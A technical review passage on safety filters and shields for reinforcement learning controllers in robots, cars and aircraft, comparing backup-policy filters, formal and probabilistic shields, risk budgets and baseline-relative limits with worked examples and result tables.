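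Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper leaves the learner in control in every state where model predictive shielding does, because model predictive shielding is gatekeeper with a single switching time. Apart from boundary cases, gatekeeper also leaves the learner in control wherever backup control barrier functions do.

They also tested the methods in two simulated tasks. In the first, a robot had to get through a narrow hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept along it, faster than the robot could move. The backup policy drove into a side pocket and waited. In the other task, a car drove along a clear motorway lane with another vehicle in the next lane, and the backup policy changed to an empty lane further over. The table gives averages over five trials:

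| Method | Hallway: learner's action unchanged | Hallway: reached the goal | Motorway: learner's action unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup control barrier function | 28.8% | No | 60.8% |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | No | 67.5% |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 100% |

Each task had only five trials, and one of the review's authors helped develop gatekeeper. Both tasks also suit gatekeeper, because in each the backup manoeuvre can be safe later even when it isn't safe now.

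### How a weak backup policy blocks harmless actions

On the motorway, two of the filters made the car change lanes even though the learner's lane was clear. They tested whether the backup manoeuvre would work soon, but did little to check whether the learner's own plan was safe. Kim and colleagues call this problem "safety evaluation on backup". In the hallway, it made the robot retreat to the pocket every time the obstacle approached, so the robot never reached the goal.

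A backup policy that brakes gently has a similar effect. At 14 metres from an obstacle, a policy that brakes at 5 m/s² can stop in time from speeds up to 11.8 m/s, but one that brakes at 2.4 m/s², the limit mentioned earlier for standing passengers, can do so only from speeds up to 8.2 m/s. With the gentler policy, the filter has to keep the car below that speed at 14 metres, even if the learner would have braked hard enough to stop in time.

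Unnecessary interventions can reduce safety if people respond by switching the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn Auto GCAS off. Its designers therefore ranked their requirements as "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions", in that order. To find out what counts as interference, a 1995 study had test pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the designers decided that the system should step in only during the last 1.5 seconds before it would be too late to pull up without touching the ground.

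### Several fallback policies at once

gatekeeper's longer look-ahead is one remedy for a weak backup policy, but it has limits. If the horizon is too short or the switching times too far apart, gatekeeper behaves almost like model predictive shielding. A longer horizon takes more computation, although the review by Kim and colleagues shows that simulating all the switching times in parallel cuts the average time in the hallway from 10.9 to 1.3 milliseconds. If the only manoeuvre available is the wrong one, looking further ahead may not help at all.

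*Policy Library CBF* (Kim, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) instead simulates a library of policies in parallel, such as braking, changing lanes and the learner's own policy. These are *fallback policies*, because nobody has shown that they stay safe after the simulation ends. The filter discards any policy whose path leads to a violation. For each remaining policy, it calculates which actions would keep that policy's path safe. It then selects the policy that permits the widest range of actions and applies the permitted action closest to the learner's proposal.

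A library of backup policies works if it covers the possible escape routes closely enough. Suppose some escape route stays 0.5 metres away from every obstacle, and a policy in the library follows that route to within 0.4 metres. That policy then stays at least 0.1 metres away from every obstacle.

Kim and colleagues tested the filter in simulations where conditions changed along the way. In one, a car drove at 10 m/s onto a patch of black ice, where the friction coefficient dropped from 1.0 to 0.25 and other vehicles blocked one or two of the three lanes. In another, a hospital robot met stretchers that filled the corridor and moved faster than it could, so it had to hide in a side room. The other two tests involved drones among moving obstacles. The table shows the share of 100 trials that ended in a collision or left the filter without a permitted action:

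| Test | Best method with one backup or fallback policy | Several backup policies, smallest change | Library, smallest change | Library, widest range of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black ice | 14% | 0% | 34% | 0% |
| Hospital corridor | 86% | 100% | 96% | 12% |
| Drone, simplified physics | 68% | 85% | 82% | 0% |
| Drone, full physics | 1% | 84% | 16% | 0% |

The two methods in the middle columns also chose among several policies, but they picked the one that changed the learner's action least. Kim and colleagues suggest that this rule lets the robot continue along its route until it has too little time or space to escape.

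The tests favour a library because Kim and colleagues designed them so that the original backup policy could stop working. In the corridor test, the single policy retraced the robot's route, while the library included plans for entering nearby rooms. The library added little when one policy was good enough, as in the last test.

The filter's guarantee is also weaker than that of the Simplex architecture. It covers only the simulated period, which was three seconds in the driving test. If no policy in the library works, the filter follows the one with the best predicted margin, without a guarantee of safety. Safety is guaranteed indefinitely only if every backup policy in the library meets further mathematical conditions and the surroundings do not change.

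### Enlarging the recoverable set

Two other papers from 2026 keep the full guarantee and try to enlarge the recoverable set. *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Lee and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that the backup policy usually has to both bring the system to the safe set $S_0$ and keep it there. To prove that the policy can keep the system there within the limits of the motors, engineers often have to make it gentle, and a gentle policy can't bring the system back from far away.

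A more forceful controller therefore handles the journey to $S_0$, with a smooth switch to the verified policy near $S_0$. The forceful controller needs no proof, since the simulation checks whether it keeps the system safe and reaches $S_0$ in time. In a simulated landing between walls, a drone using the standard method stayed too close to $S_0$ to reach its goal. With a separate controller, the drone got much closer to the goal, and it landed there when the controller also adjusted its settings during the flight.

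Uzun and Daş (2026), in *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion*, store regions around backup paths that have already passed the check. A new simulation only has to reach one of these regions, because the backup policy is known to lead from there to $S_0$. For example, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² takes two seconds to stop from 10 m/s. If the program has already stored a region around the state of 5 m/s with 6.5 metres to go, a one-second simulation from 10 m/s with 14 metres to go is enough. In their simulation, a drone completed its task safely with a shorter look-ahead than the standard method needs. The stored regions stay valid only as long as the safety limits and the system's physics don't change.

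### Learning the dynamics while driving

All these checks need a model of how the system moves. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) presents a method that learns this model during operation. It uses a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts the next state and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The method must start with a backup policy and a set of states that this policy is known never to leave.

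Before each action, the program predicts, for each of the next $N$ steps, a region that should contain the system's state if the learner acts once and the backup policy then takes over. The regions are larger where data are scarce. The learner may act only if every region lies within the safety limits and the last one lies inside the backup policy's safe set. Between drives, the learner trains in the learned model, where crashes do no damage.

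If each check fails with probability at most $\epsilon_t$, the probability of any failure is at most the sum of the $\epsilon_t$. With a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 per step, a run of 1,000 steps is safe with probability at least 90%. This bound applies only once the model's uncertainty estimates are accurate. Early in training they weren't, and violations occurred.

By the end of training, the method had no violations in any of ten simulated tasks, with five training runs for each. The table compares it on three of them with model predictive shielding, which received the exact dynamics and no random disturbances, and with two methods that limit only the average cost. Each entry gives the average reward and the probability of a safe run:

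| Task | Goodall and Belardinelli | Model predictive shielding | CPO | PPO with a Lagrange multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car climbing out of a valley | 91.3, 100% | 85.1, 100% | −30.4, 99.5% | 73.2, 88% |
| Steering around an obstacle | 22.9, 100% | −1.8, 100% | 15.3, 94% | 34.2, 0% |
| Moving a cart while balancing a pole | 30.7, 100% | 43.2, 100% | 152.0, 98% | 171.0, 81% |

Safety greatly reduced reward in the pole-balancing task, where both shielded methods earned far less than the others. In another task, a one-legged robot had to hop forward without falling. The backup policy took over at every step, so the robot earned the full reward for staying upright but the learned policy never acted. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the quality of the backup policy and the small set of states in which engineers could verify it.

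The shield also has to stay on after training. Goodall and Belardinelli found that the learned policy could still be unsafe without it, which they attributed to a trade-off between reward and safety.

### When the model, the sensors or the switch is wrong

If the model overestimates how hard the car can brake, the filter can accept states from which the car can't recover. In the braking example, suppose the road is wet and the car can slow by only 3 m/s². Stopping from 10 m/s then takes 16.7 metres, not the 10 metres the model predicts. The filter calculates a margin of 4 metres, but the car hits the obstacle at 4 m/s even if it brakes at once. Assuming worst-case friction prevents this but makes the car brake too early on dry roads. Estimating friction during the drive doesn't fully solve the problem, because in the black-ice test the estimate changed only when the car was already on the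 ice.

Small sensor errors matter most near the edge of the recoverable set. A car that holds a speed of 10 m/s for half a second and then brakes takes 15 metres to stop. If the sensor reads 15 metres when the obstacle is 14 metres away, the filter allows the car to hold its speed, and the car hits the obstacle at about 3 m/s. A buffer of a metre or two would cover an error of this size, but the filter would again intervene earlier.

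A failed sensor can make the backup policy dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues note that an F-16 with a faulty navigation system could roll upside down and pull into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore monitors the systems it depends on and doesn't activate if one of them has failed, which leaves the pilot without its protection. It also stays off during landing and aerial refuelling, when a sudden pull-up could cause an accident.

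If the decision module wrongly refuses an action, the system loses some performance, but if it wrongly accepts one, the car may leave the recoverable set, and the backup policy may then be unable to prevent a crash. Checking the path only at separate instants can cause a wrong acceptance, because a violation may occur between them.

The logic becomes harder to get right when several dangers arise together. Some aircraft have a separate monitor and recovery manoeuvre for each danger, and the decision module deals with the most urgent one first. Hobbs and colleagues describe a case in which an aircraft is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted area. The system pulls up first, and the aircraft crosses the boundary before the manoeuvre to keep it inside begins. An integrated system could choose a manoeuvre that avoids both dangers, but it costs much more and takes longer to develop.

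## Shields compared with limits relative to a baseline

A backup filter allows an action only if one particular policy could recover afterwards. On the middle road of the first section, a filter that relies on braking must intervene before a car at 20 m/s comes within 40 metres of the wall, although the car could still avoid the wall by swerving at 18 metres. A shield computed from a formal requirement needs an exact statement of what must not happen, but no baseline. It accounts for every way of continuing, so with the same model of the car it could wait until 18 metres to intervene.

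### Computing a shield from a requirement

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) write the safety requirement in *linear temporal logic*, which extends ordinary logic with terms such as "always", "next" and "until". A requirement can be as simple as keeping at least 1 litre of water in a tank. It can also depend on the past, as when a valve must stay open for at least three seconds after it is opened. A program translates the requirement into an automaton that tracks the information the requirement depends on, such as how long the valve has been open.

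The program then combines the automaton with a simplified model of the surroundings and treats the result as a game. In each round, the environment makes any move the model allows, and the controller responds with an action. The controller wins if it never breaks the requirement. To find the states from which it can always win, the program starts with every state that doesn't break the requirement. It removes any state where the environment can make a move that leaves the controller with no action sure to keep the game in the set, and repeats this until there are no more states to remove. The shield permits exactly the actions that keep the game within the remaining states.

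Suppose a car moves towards a cliff in whole squares. Each turn it can change its speed by one square per turn at most, and then it moves. With five free squares ahead and a speed of 3, it has these options:

| New speed | Squares left after the move | Squares needed to stop | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 6 | Blocks |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | Blocks |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Permits |

The shield can give the learner a list of permitted actions, or replace a forbidden action after the learner chooses it. Either way, the requirement holds during and after training, with any learning algorithm, as long as the model covers everything the real environment can do. The model can leave out anything that doesn't affect the requirement, but it can still become large. A simplified Pac-Man game used by Galesloot and colleagues, with two ghosts in a 7-by-7 maze, has $49^3 = 117{,}649$ states, and a third ghost would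 raise this to about 5.8 million.

### Risk thresholds and risk budgets

The game assumes that the environment always makes the worst possible move. If every action carries some small risk, a shield based on this assumption blocks all of them. A *probabilistic shield* uses the size of the risk instead. Let $q(s,a)$ be the probability of breaking the requirement if the controller takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then behaves as safely as possible. The simplest rule permits the action if $q(s,a) \le \theta$, for a fixed threshold $\theta$.

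*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) sets the limit relative to the safest available action:

$$\delta\, q(s,a) \;\le\; \min_{a'} q(s,a').$$

With $\delta = 1$ the shield permits only the safest actions, with $\delta = 0.5$ it permits up to twice the lowest risk, and with $\delta = 0$ it blocks nothing. This limit is also relative, but it compares each action with the safest possible behaviour rather than with a trusted policy.

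Both rules check each decision separately, so risks can add up. Suppose overtaking causes a crash 4% of the time and the car can otherwise continue without risk. A threshold of 10% permits the car to overtake every time, but the probability of a crash reaches 56% after 20 attempts.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) limits the risk of a whole run by giving the controller a *violation budget*. Before each action, the controller assigns a new budget to every state that could come next. Each budget must be at least the lowest possible risk from that state, which is 100% after a crash, and the expected new budget may not exceed the current one.

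If the budget starts at 10%, the first overtaking manoeuvre leaves 6.25%, because $0.04 + 0.96 \times 0.0625 = 0.10$. The second leaves 2.3%. A third would need 4%, so the shield permits it only as part of a random choice, with a probability of at most 59%. The total risk never exceeds 10%. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, every policy that meets the requirement in the model remains available to the learner.

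### Beating the baseline and meeting the requirement

A policy can be safer than the baseline and still fail the requirement, or meet the requirement and be less safe than the baseline. Suppose the requirement allows at most 10 crashes in 100,000 trips. If the baseline crashes 40 times in that many trips and the learner 20 times, the learner fails the requirement, but switching to it would still prevent 20 crashes. If the baseline crashes twice and the learner 8 times, the learner meets the requirement, but switching to it would cause 6 more crashes.

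The learner can also do damage that the requirement doesn't cover. Suppose a bus's old controller never braked harder than 2.4 m/s², so standing passengers kept their balance. A learned controller never hits anything but brakes at 6 m/s² at every stop, and passengers fall. A shield that only prevents collisions would permit this. A comparison with the old controller would count the falls if the measure of harm includes injuries to passengers. Engineers still have to decide what to measure, but they don't have to decide in advance how many falls are acceptable.

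### When a violation is unavoidable

A car on the middle road that is 10 metres from the wall and travelling at 20 m/s will crash whatever it does. A formal shield permits no action in this state, because its guarantee covers only runs that start in a winning state. A probabilistic shield with a fixed threshold also blocks every action. For such states, Galesloot and colleagues permit the action that comes closest to meeting the threshold, along with any others whose risk is within a set range of that action's risk. The relative shield from 2018 always leaves at least one action available, because it never blocks the safest one.

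However, every action now leads to a crash with probability 1, so both of these rules permit every action. The car hits the wall at 17 m/s if it brakes and at 22 m/s if it accelerates at 5 m/s². A harm constraint that measures violations by impact speed still distinguishes these actions and requires the learner to do at least as well as braking. Engineers could make a shield do something similar by adding a second requirement, such as never hitting anything at more than 18 m/s, but they would have to choose that speed themselves.

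### Blocking actions riskier than the baseline's

One way to combine the two approaches is to let the baseline determine what the shield blocks. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, do this with a baseline policy $\mu$ that is reasonably safe from the start of a run. Let $V^{\mu}(s)$ be the probability that $\mu$ eventually enters an unsafe state from $s$, with later violations discounted. Let $Q^{\mu}(s,a)$ be the same probability if the controller first takes action $a$ and $\mu$ then takes over. The difference is the action's *advantage*,

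$$A^{\mu}(s,a) = Q^{\mu}(s,a) - V^{\mu}(s),$$

although here a positive value means more danger. If the advantage exceeds a threshold $\eta$, the baseline acts instead.

If the baseline has a 3% risk from the current state and $\eta$ is zero, the rule permits an action with a 2% risk and blocks one with a 5% risk. If the baseline is certain to crash, no action can be riskier, so the rule permits every action. At 30 metres from the wall, where it is too late to brake, a learner that has begun to swerve can therefore keep swerving.

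The safety guarantee follows from an identity called the *performance difference lemma*. Let $\pi'$ be the learner's policy with the rule switched on, and let $c_t$ be 1 at the step when the system becomes unsafe and 0 at all others. On any run,

$$\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\big(c_t + \gamma V^{\mu}(s_{t+1}) - V^{\mu}(s_t)\big) = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t c_t - V^{\mu}(s_0),$$

because each $V^{\mu}$ term except the first cancels with its neighbour. Now average both sides over the runs that $\pi'$ could produce. The sum on the right becomes the risk under $\pi'$. On the left, the average of $c_t + \gamma V^{\mu}(s_{t+1})$ for a given state and action is $Q^{\mu}(s_t,a_t)$, so each bracket becomes an advantage. This gives the lemma:

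$$V^{\pi'}(s_0) - V^{\mu}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t A^{\mu}(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Every action the rule permits has an advantage of at most $\eta$. When the baseline acts, its advantage over itself averages zero. The sum is therefore at most $\eta + \gamma\eta + \gamma^2\eta + \dots$, and

$$V^{\pi'}(s_0) \;\le\; V^{\mu}(s_0) + \frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\eta = 0$, the shielded learner is at least as safe as the baseline, whatever actions it proposes. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\eta = 0.0001$, the learner can add at most one percentage point of risk. Errors in the risk estimates add up in the same way, so if the estimates can be 0.001 too low at each step, the bound rises by ten percentage points.

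The bound applies to average risk, so crashes avoided on ice can still offset new crashes on dry roads, as in the dry-or-icy example.

Wagener and colleagues also want the learner to be safe after the shield is removed. During training, they treat every intervention as the end of the run, with a penalty of 1. Since every state has at least one permitted action, the best policy for this modified task never triggers an intervention. An ordinary learning algorithm can search for this policy without a Lagrange multiplier.

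The drawback is that the learner can't use any strategy the rule blocks. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100. If the best policy would trigger the rule in about 1% of runs, the theorem limits the loss to 2 points, plus any shortfall from the learning algorithm itself.

That shortfall also weakens the safety guarantee for the unshielded policy, because it raises the bound on the policy's risk by the same number. Ending training 0.01 points short of the best return raises the bound by 0.01, or one percentage point. Ending 1 point short raises it to at least 100%, which guarantees nothing. Few training runs come within 0.01 points of the best possible return out of 100, so the case for switching the shield off depends mainly on tests.

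Wagener and colleagues tested shielded learners on two simulated robots. One earned rewards for moving fast along a circle but had to stay inside an area smaller than the circle, and its baseline policy slowed it to a stop. The other, a running robot called the half-cheetah, had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. On the half-cheetah, the shielded learners had orders of magnitude fewer violations during training than methods that only limit average cost. After training, they earned rewards similar to those of CPO, one of those methods.

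One version of the shield used a simple rule that predicted the height after the next action. There were no violations in training, but the policy was consistently unsafe once the shield was off. Wagener and colleagues think the rule probably left some states with no permitted action, so the learner could not find a policy that avoided interventions. A policy trained with a shield that planned several steps ahead remained safe without it.

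### Shielding a policy computed from records

Galesloot and colleagues compute the shield they add to safe policy improvement from the same records as the new policy. They assume that engineers know which states are unsafe, which are targets, and which transitions are possible, but not how likely the transitions are. The method works as follows:

1. Estimate the probability of each transition from the records and place an interval around it. If $N$ is the number of times the action appears in that state, the interval extends $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta_T)/(2N)}$ in each direction, where $\delta_T$ is the permitted chance of error for one transition.
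2. For each action, calculate the probability of reaching a target without first entering an unsafe state. Assume the worst probabilities within the intervals and the safest choices afterwards.
3. Block the action unless this probability is above $1-\theta$.
4. Remove the blocked actions from the baseline and divide their probability equally among the permitted ones.
5. Apply baseline bootstrapping, which copies this shielded baseline wherever records are thin and improves the policy elsewhere.

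Suppose an environment has 1,000 possible transitions and we want 90% confidence that all the intervals are correct, so $\delta_T = 0.0001$. One action leads into a hole in 5% of its records and otherwise leads to a state with a 95% chance of success. With 100 records, the interval extends 22 percentage points each way, so the risk of the hole could be as high as 27%, and the worst-case chance of success is $0.73 \times 0.95 \approx 69\%$. At $\theta = 0.2$, the shield blocks the action. With 1,000 records, the risk is at most 12% and the chance of success is at least 84%, so the shield permits it.

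In the earlier braking example, the baseline coasted 5% of the time, and baseline bootstrapping kept that rate because only ten records showed the result of coasting. If the shield blocks coasting, the shielded baseline brakes fully 72.5% of the time and gently 27.5%. Since both kinds of braking have enough records, the final policy always brakes gently.

With high probability, every permitted action leaves some way to continue with a risk of at most $\theta$. The risk of a whole run can still exceed $\theta$, because the policy might not continue that way and because this threshold, like other fixed thresholds, doesn't account for risks the controller has already taken. The guarantee of improvement is now relative to the shielded baseline, so the new policy can do worse than the original baseline if the shield removes risky actions that earned a lot of reward.

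Galesloot and colleagues tested the method on four tasks, with 1,000 runs for each dataset size. They compared two improvement methods with and without the shield, by average score and by the average of the worst ten runs. Unsafe states always carried a negative reward and safe ones never did. The results appear as curves, which support these comparisons:

| Task | States | $\theta$ | Average score with the shield | Worst 1% of runs with the shield |
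|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random problems with traps | 50 | 0.2 | Slightly below zero with little data, but better than without | Generally better than without |
| Wet Chicken, a boat above a waterfall | 26 | 0.2 | Above zero | Generally better than without |
| Frozen Lake, a slippery grid with holes | 64 | 0.2 | Just above zero with little data | Generally better than without |
| Pac-Man | 117,649 | 0.01 | Above zero | Better than the average without, at every dataset size |

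Some worst-case averages were very low, falling below −60 in Wet Chicken, −5 in Frozen Lake and −4 in the random problems, where the plots had to be cut off.

The shield helped most when data were scarce. With enough data, the methods did about equally well with or without it. On small Frozen Lake datasets, the shielded policies stayed out of the holes but never reached the goal. In some tasks, the shielded baseline did worse as the dataset grew. More data narrows the intervals, so riskier actions pass the fixed threshold. Galesloot and colleagues chose thresholds that worked well on small datasets, which may have contributed to the shield's advantage there.

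The scores also mix safety with success, so a positive average doesn't show how often a policy entered an unsafe state. The proof for the intervals also has a gap, because the inequality it uses applies to observed frequencies, but the experiments centre the intervals on estimates that a statistical prior pulls towards equal probabilities.

Other tests support using intervals rather than single estimates. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues built shields from 10 to 20,000 samples of each action in each state, in two versions of three simulated tasks. A shield based on single estimates often broke the safety limit with small and medium samples. Shields based on intervals stayed within the limit but earned less reward until the samples were larger. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, small samples left so much uncertainty that no shield could meet the requirement. The researchers measured safety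 over only 15 episodes at a time, with three random seeds, so the tests could miss rare violations.

### Does a shield restrict exploration too much?

Vaskov and colleagues prefer penalties to shields in simulation because simulated crashes do no damage and a shield limits what the learner can try. How much that limit matters depends on the shield. A shield that relies on braking can keep the learner from ever discovering that a late swerve works. A shield with a violation budget and an accurate model excludes only policies that break the requirement, so the learner loses no usable policy if the finished controller has to meet the same requirement.

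If a shield always keeps the car out of states where a crash is unavoidable, the learner never finds out how to make such a crash less severe. This matters if other drivers can push the car into such a state, or if the shield is removed after training. A simulator can provide experience of these states at no risk, so the case for using penalties instead of a shield is strong there.

However, more freedom to crash doesn't always lead to a better policy. In the half-cheetah tests, shielded learners got about as much reward as CPO with far fewer violations. Vaskov and colleagues didn't test a shield, so their results can't show whether the extra freedom helped. Engineers could also train with a harm constraint in simulation and add a shield when they deploy the policy. They would then need to test the two together, because the shield's interventions could put the policy in situations that never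 came up in training.

On a real road, where crashes are not free, the argument no longer applies. The choice then depends on what engineers have available and which failures they most need to prevent:

| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees | What it leaves unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm constraint | A default policy and a simulator that can replay the same random events | A policy that satisfies it does no worse than the default under the same conditions, but training may not find such a policy | Accidents the default would also have had |
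| Safe policy improvement | Many records of the baseline's actions and their results | With high probability, an average return no more than a small margin below the baseline's | Rare accidents that higher rewards elsewhere can offset |
| Conservative exploration | A baseline with a known or measurable return, and a system that can recover from poor trials | With high probability, expected performance during learning stays above a set share of the baseline's | Single dangerous trips, if earlier savings or other rewards can pay for them |
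| Backup filter | A backup policy, a set of states it can keep safe, and a model with known error limits | No violations from any state where the backup can recover, whatever the learner proposes | States where the backup cannot recover, and errors in the model or sensors |
| Formal shield | An exact requirement and a model of everything that affects it | The requirement always holds, or holds with a stated probability if the shield tracks the risk of the whole run | Damage the requirement doesn't mention, states where nothing can meet it, and errors in the model |
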